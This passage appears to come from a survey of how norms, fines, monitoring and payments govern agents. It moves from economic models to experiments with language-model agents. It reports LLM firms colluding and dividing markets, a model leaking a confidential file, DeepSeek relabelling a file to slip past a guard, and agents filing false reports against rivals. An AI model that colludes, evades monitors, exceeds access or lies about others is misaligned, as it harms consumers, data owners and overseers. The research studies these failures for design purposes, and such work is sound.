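| 3 | 75% | 3.99 |
| 1 | 25% | 4.89 |
| 5, then 3 | 100% | 2.55 |
| 5, then 3, then 2, then 1 | 100% | 0.95 |

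Starting with a limit of 1 would leave the air almost as dirty as having no law. The last two rows are based on the assumption that couriers adapt after each step, so that once everybody has complied with a limit of 5, nobody wants to emit more than 5. If the limit then drops to 3, a courier gains at most 2 by breaking the law. The couriers who already emit less than 3 start reporting the others, each courier who begins to comply becomes another potential reporter, and soon everybody complies. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, behaviour adapts because agents want to match the people around them, and gradual tightening can succeed where a sudden change fails.

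In the simplified version, raising the fine to 9 or more eventually gets everybody to comply with a limit of 1. The 10% of couriers who never wanted to emit more than that report enough lawbreakers to make others comply, who then report lawbreakers too. Acemoglu and Jackson find that higher fines and better public enforcement reduce the number of lawbreakers, but those who remain break the law by more.

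London also tightened its rules in steps, and most vehicles already met the standard each time the zone expanded. Its cameras don't depend on neighbours reporting one another, which removes the main danger in the model. Public hostility can still reduce detection. People have vandalised cameras, and the authority has to keep repairing and replacing them.

### Models that use both tools

Economists have studied combinations of limits and payments since at least the 1970s. In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed that a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs of cutting pollution should issue licences for a fixed amount of pollution, pay firms for licences they don't use, and charge them for pollution beyond their licences.

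The courier example shows why this helps. Suppose the city doesn't know whether the courier saves $4x - x^2$ or $8x - x^2$ by emitting $x$ units of soot. The first unit does 2 of harm, and each further unit does 3. To maximize savings minus harm, the city wants the courier to emit 1 unit in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

| Policy | Emissions if savings are low | Emissions if savings are high |
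|---|---|---|
| What the city wants | 1 | 2.5 |
| Limit of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge of 2 per unit | 1 | 3 |
| Charge of 3 per unit | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Licence for 1 unit, 2 for each unit unused, 3 for each unit above | 1 | 2.5 |

Only the combination gives the right result in both cases. London's zone is partly similar, since drivers who meet the standard pay nothing and others can pay a charge instead of meeting it. However, it doesn't pay drivers for doing better than the standard.

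Combining a ban with a payment can also lower the cost of an outcome in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model. With payments alone, keeping both couriers Clean costs the trade association 2, or 1 for each. Suppose the city can take the Dirty van from A but not from B. If it does, and the association pays B slightly more than 1 to drive Clean, both drive Clean and the association pays about half as much. The principal does not have to pay an agent if a ban removes all of that agent's profitable deviations. The saving comes at A's expense, because only B is paid.

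Searching for a combination of norms and rewards need not be harder than searching for rewards alone. For agents who maximise mean payoff, the procedure of Gutierrez and colleagues could guess a reward scheme and a list of bans at the same time, so the problem stays in the same complexity classes. Adding norms to Najib and Perelli's reward machines would take more work, because a norm with memory and a machine with memory would both have to track the history of play.

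A principal may also be able to change what agents want. In *Repairing Multi-Player Games*, Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2015) look for changes to agents' goals that give a concurrent game an equilibrium, where each goal concerns the whole run of the game. Strengthening or weakening a goal has a cost, and satisfying goals in the new equilibrium has a benefit. The designer looks for the changes that best balance the two.

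A designer can fix the two-lamp game, in which one agent wants the lamps to match and the other wants them to differ, by slightly weakening the second agent's goal. If that goal is also satisfied whenever the second agent's own lamp is on, both agents get what they want with both lamps on. This change leaves every action available and requires no payments, but the designer has to be able to rewrite an agent's goal. That is possible for a company that programs its own robots but not for a city dealing with couriers, though a norm that people internalise has a similar effect.

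## Experiments with AI agents

The agents in the formal models have fixed preferences and choose the strategy that best satisfies them. A language model, which generates text in response to written instructions called a prompt, need not behave this way. A developer can tell it to maximise profit, but its choices also depend on its training and on the wording of the prompt. Equilibrium calculations may therefore fail to predict what it does, and researchers have begun to test norms and incentives directly on language models.

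### Firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two goods and two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each good to make, and a good's price falls as its total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can still collude by each making only the good it produces more cheaply.

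The set-up follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. If the two firms together make $Q$ units of a good, its price is $100 - Q/2$. Each firm's cheaper good costs it 40 per unit to make, and the other good costs it 50. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444. If the firms collude, and each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, each earns 1,800. Either firm could then gain 200 in a single round by making 20 units of its rival's good, but in repeated play the threat of retaliation can sustain this division of the market, just as it can keep both couriers Clean.

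Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion and market division, which nobody enforced. In the third, one program checked the firms' output for signs of market division and another applied sanctions from a published schedule. The sanctions rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, and each pairing played 15 runs per condition.

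The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how much more concentrated and specialised production was than in the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the mean grade even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Monitoring and sanctions lowered the mean grade in all six pairings.

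But sanctions did not work quite as the deterrence condition suggests. At the payoffs above, even the lowest fine takes 630 from a colluding firm, which is enough to deter collusion if the monitor catches about 56% of violations. In equilibrium, the firms would then compete and none would be fined. Instead, the system issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms seem to have changed their behavior more because they had been penalized than because they expected to be.

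The monitor and the grades also use the same measures of concentration and specialisation. A firm that learned to avoid the patterns the monitor detects would get a better grade even if it found another way to keep prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for part of that fall. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that this study and similar ones use heavily restricted set-ups, often with only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

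### When a written rule is enough

A bare instruction worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where language models set prices and a prompt told them to avoid collusion without explaining how. In most versions of the experiment, prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the Nash equilibrium price, so the agents earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. In a version where the agents had little data, the average price was $1.44.

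In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), which used the model DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the Nash level. Changing the firms' payoffs to include the damages they could expect to pay for colluding brought prices close to the Nash level, and a random new entrant to the market lowered them further.

Rules may work better when agents can easily tell what counts as a violation. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a model a task involving a confidential file. The model could pass the task to a specialist inside or outside its own organisation, but the file could go outside only with approval or, in some cases, after authorised sanitisation. Choosing the outside specialist was worth 10, or 9 if the model asked for approval first, and choosing the inside one was worth 10,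 8, 5 or 2. Models from four families played 384 episodes under each set of rules.

With no rule in the prompt, the models sent the file out improperly in 46 episodes. A short rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to zero. The detailed rule explained that ordinary changes to a file, such as relabelling it, do not lift the restriction. With no rule, lowering the payoff for the inside option from 10 to 2 raised the violation rate from 0% to 20.8%, even though the model could have received 9 by asking for approval.

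The ban on market division is harder to apply. Even in the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes more of the good it can produce more cheaply, so a firm has to judge how much specialisation is too much. This may be one reason the written ban failed there.

Abdullah X also tested regimentation, using software that blocks forbidden transfers. One version checked the file's current label, which the model could change, and 22 violations got through, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2. Another version checked the file's original restrictions and stopped every violation. It blocked attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the model then completed the task properly. Only one model made decisions in each episode, so the experiment tests obedience to a rule more than interaction between agents.

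Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated settlement whose central ledger rejects every invalid act. The ledger's guarantees held when a language model replaced the programmed inhabitants. The experiment did not include capable agents looking for a way around the ledger, like the one DeepSeek found around the first guard.

### High prices that nobody defends

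Collusion between firms is an equilibrium only if undercutting is unprofitable, usually because the other firms would punish it. High prices alone do not show whether firms would punish undercutting. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested this by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so apart from some noise in how the models run, any difference came from the forced cut.

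They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned more profit more likely in future. What the model learned depended on its opponent in training:

- **A copy of itself:** The model learned to add a fixed amount to its costs. Its prices were near the Nash level, and it ignored its rival's cuts.
- **A rival that copied the model's last price:** The model learned to keep its price high. When two copies of the trained model then played each other, they earned 1.5 times the Nash profit, but neither responded when the other cut its price by 10%.
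- **A rival that often undercut:** The model learned to match price cuts. Two copies again earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but this time a firm that cut its price by 10% lost money because its rival followed.

The pairs trained against the second and third opponents charged almost the same prices. In the pair that never responded, either firm could have gained by undercutting the other, so the pair's high prices were not an equilibrium. The matching pair enforced its prices only against large cuts, since a cut of up to 5% was still profitable. Training against the undercutting rival produced enforcement in only four of nine runs.

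Tran and Yu also tested language models that they prompted but did not train. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models also wrote about price wars but never started one, so an agent's stated plans are poor evidence of how it would treat a defector.

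A principal who wants lower prices needs to know whether the agents setting them respond to each other. Making it harder for firms to see each other's prices could break a cartel that depends on retaliation, but it would not affect firms that already ignore each other. The grades in *Institutional AI* measure outcomes, so they cannot show either whether the ungoverned firms were enforcing their division of the market or whether competition under sanctions was an equilibrium.

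The audit covered only small trained models in simple markets, and nine training runs are too few to establish how often enforcement emerges. The audit also requires a market that researchers can copy or at least closely replicate.

### False reports

A principal may want agents to punish one another, as people often do. In experiments where people can contribute to a common fund, letting them pay to punish low contributors raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain for language models of any size it tested. One agent in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of a similar game, preferred to reward contributors. Agents may do better when they can avoid defectors. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Fu and colleagues raised cooperation from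 0.19 to 0.85 by combining reputations with the ability to cut links to defectors.

Peers can also report violations to a central authority, but they may lie. In the earlier model of a website whose users check each other's posts, a monitor could always prove a violation, so nobody gained from a false accusation. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied reporting without such proof in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*.

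Ye and Steinhardt ran three simulations. In the first, marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users. In the second, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred, and in the third, fishing companies shared a lake. Each simulation had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Half the agents were "bad". They created some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by prompting the model to win at all costs. Some versions of the prompt also included hints or explicit instructions to abuse reporting.

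Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run. The bad agents broke the norms and filed false reports against competitors. Those trained on bad advice and insecure code did this without being trained to abuse reports. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same trained agents mostly told the truth. A company that overfishes hurts everyone else on the lake, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders.

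One remedy is to have a small language model check each report before anyone is removed. This helped in every setting, but a false reporter could try again. Removing agents who filed false reports stopped these repeated attempts, but it also removed good agents who had made an honest mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score. If $v$ of its reports have proved valid and $f$ false, the score is

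$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new agent starts with a score of ⅔. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to the suspicion against the accused, and it checks the accused once suspicion reaches ⅔. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while reports from known liars count for less.

The weakness is that an agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, it still has a score of 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report cost more than the last:

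$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

With $k = 3$, ten true and ten false reports give an agent a score of 0.07, and a check would require ten reports from agents with that score. The score keeps falling as long as the agent keeps lying at the same rate.

The table compares the mechanisms by how well they removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than random removal, and a score of 2 means roughly that the mechanism removed twice as large a share of the bad agents as of the good ones. The first three columns are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. The last column gives each mechanism's worst score across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

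| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. Removing false reporters worked best in several settings where the prompt encouraged abuse, because the agents there lied so often that they were soon removed. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes them the safer choice for a principal who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect. They also needed less checking than the second mechanism in eight settings.

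Real agents do not divide neatly into good and bad, and a clever one might deceive the model that checks reports. Ye and Steinhardt also varied only how the system handles evidence. Every norm carried the same penalty, removal, and no agent was paid for an accurate report.

### Changing only the payments

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of payments when every action remains available and permitted. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but self-interest leads to defection. In single rounds with nothing added to encourage cooperation, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected.

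The researchers then let the agents write contracts, which specify payments between players for particular actions. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract can make a lone defector pay the cooperator, just as a lone Dirty driver pays the Clean one in the courier scheme.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The agents could also repeat the game with the same partner, see records of a new partner's past behaviour, or let a mediator play for them.

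| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Records of past behaviour | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms. The large differences show that the existence of a good equilibrium is a poor guide to whether language models will reach it. Under contracts, defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium because the agents can reject the contract, so contracts achieve only weak implementation in the terms of equilibrium design. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, the average under contracts rose to almost 1.

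These contracts need no outside principal to choose the payments, but something still has to enforce them. The games were also small. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language models performed poorly on a bargaining task when the agents' positions were unequal.

In other studies, an outside principal sets the incentives. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning can take a fast, polluting route to its goal or a detour that reduces pollution. A simple subsidy led it to choose the detour more often. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner sets income tax rates, and simulated workers adjust how much they work in response.

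### Agents that care about the group

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules and payments alone cannot secure the best outcome in realistic settings, and that developers should also build prosocial agents, which value other agents' welfare as well as their own. If $u_i$ is an agent's own payoff and $W$ is the sum of everyone's payoffs, a prosocial agent maximises

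$$u_i + \lambda W,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much weight it gives to the group.

The couriers' filters, which the city cannot monitor, show why this could help. Suppose a courier gains 1 by removing its filter but lowers the couriers' total earnings by 2, whatever its rival does. A selfish courier removes the filter, but a prosocial one keeps it without monitoring if $2\lambda > 1$, that is, if its weight $\lambda$ on total earnings is above ½.

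Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns contracts that cannot distinguish between situations calling for different actions. It assumes that under any rules the designer could write, in some situations no outcome that is best for the group is an equilibrium among selfish agents. Average welfare must then fall short of the maximum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument's strength depends on how often the assumption holds. The assumption fails if the designer can observe everything relevant or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

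In the main experiment, five language models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. Some prompts told the agents to maximise their own payoff, some told them to maximise the group's, and others gave neither instruction. A score of 100 means the agents always reached the best outcome for the group.

| | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to serve the group |
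|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Enforcing contracts made selfish agents cooperate more, but they put in less effort on whatever the contracts could not cover. When the researchers stopped letting agents choose how much effort to make, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16.

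Agents with neither instruction did about as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one. This resembles the respect for rules that Gächter and colleagues found in people. However, the agents without a contract could not communicate, so some of the improvement may come from talking rather than from the agreement.

The prompt told prosocial agents to pursue the same goal that the experiment measured, which makes their near-perfect scores less surprising. Because that instruction is also a written norm, the experiment supports written norms as much as it supports prosocial character. It does not show that developers can train a concern for others that survives pressure to compete. In a simpler version of the games without such an instruction, four of the five models behaved as if $\lambda$ were close to zero.

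Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations of a shared fishery. Making the agents prosocial increased the total catch and kept the fish stock alive about four months longer on average. Enforced contracts did not increase the catch, partly because the agents set limits that were too strict and rarely revised them. However, a single selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and cause the fishery to collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before cooperating, which would again require a monitor.

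*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) modelled households that farm and fish. When a tax made the households' payoffs reflect the costs they imposed on others, both the richest and the poorest ended up wealthier than when the agents were prompted to be balanced or altruistic. The two interventions acted on the agents differently, because the tax was part of the payoffs from which the researchers calculated an equilibrium, whereas altruism was only an instruction in the prompt.

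### Which comparisons these designs allow

To separate the effect of a norm from that of an incentive, an experiment needs some agents that face only a prohibition and others that face only a change in payoffs. Most of these studies include only one of these groups.

| Study | Norm without enforcement | Payoff change alone | Norm with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Little effect | Not tested | Large effect |
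| Garra | Partial effect | Prices near Nash | Not tested |
| Abdullah X | No violations if the rule is detailed | More violations as the lawful option pays less | No violations if the guard checks the original restrictions |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Not tested | Not tested | Depends on how the system treats reports |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Not tested | Large effect | Not tested |

Garra's experiment compares norms and incentives most directly, and the payoff change did better than the warning. But a stronger warning or a smaller charge might have reversed that result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare a bare norm with a package of monitoring, fines, warnings and credits, so their result cannot show whether the same fines would have worked without a prohibition.

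A fuller design would have four groups: no intervention, a prohibition, a charge, and a prohibition backed by a fine equal to the charge. Comparing the last two would test Hoeft and colleagues' prediction that a fine produces more compliance than a tax of the same size. None of these experiments makes that comparison with language models.

Such an experiment would also have to separate the effect of the payment from the effect of its description. A language model usually learns of a fine by reading about it, and the word "fine" may affect its choice as much as the amount does. In an experiment by Abdullah X, agents shared a limited resource under a cap on how much each could receive. Telling them the size of the cap changed how much they requested, although the cap was the same.
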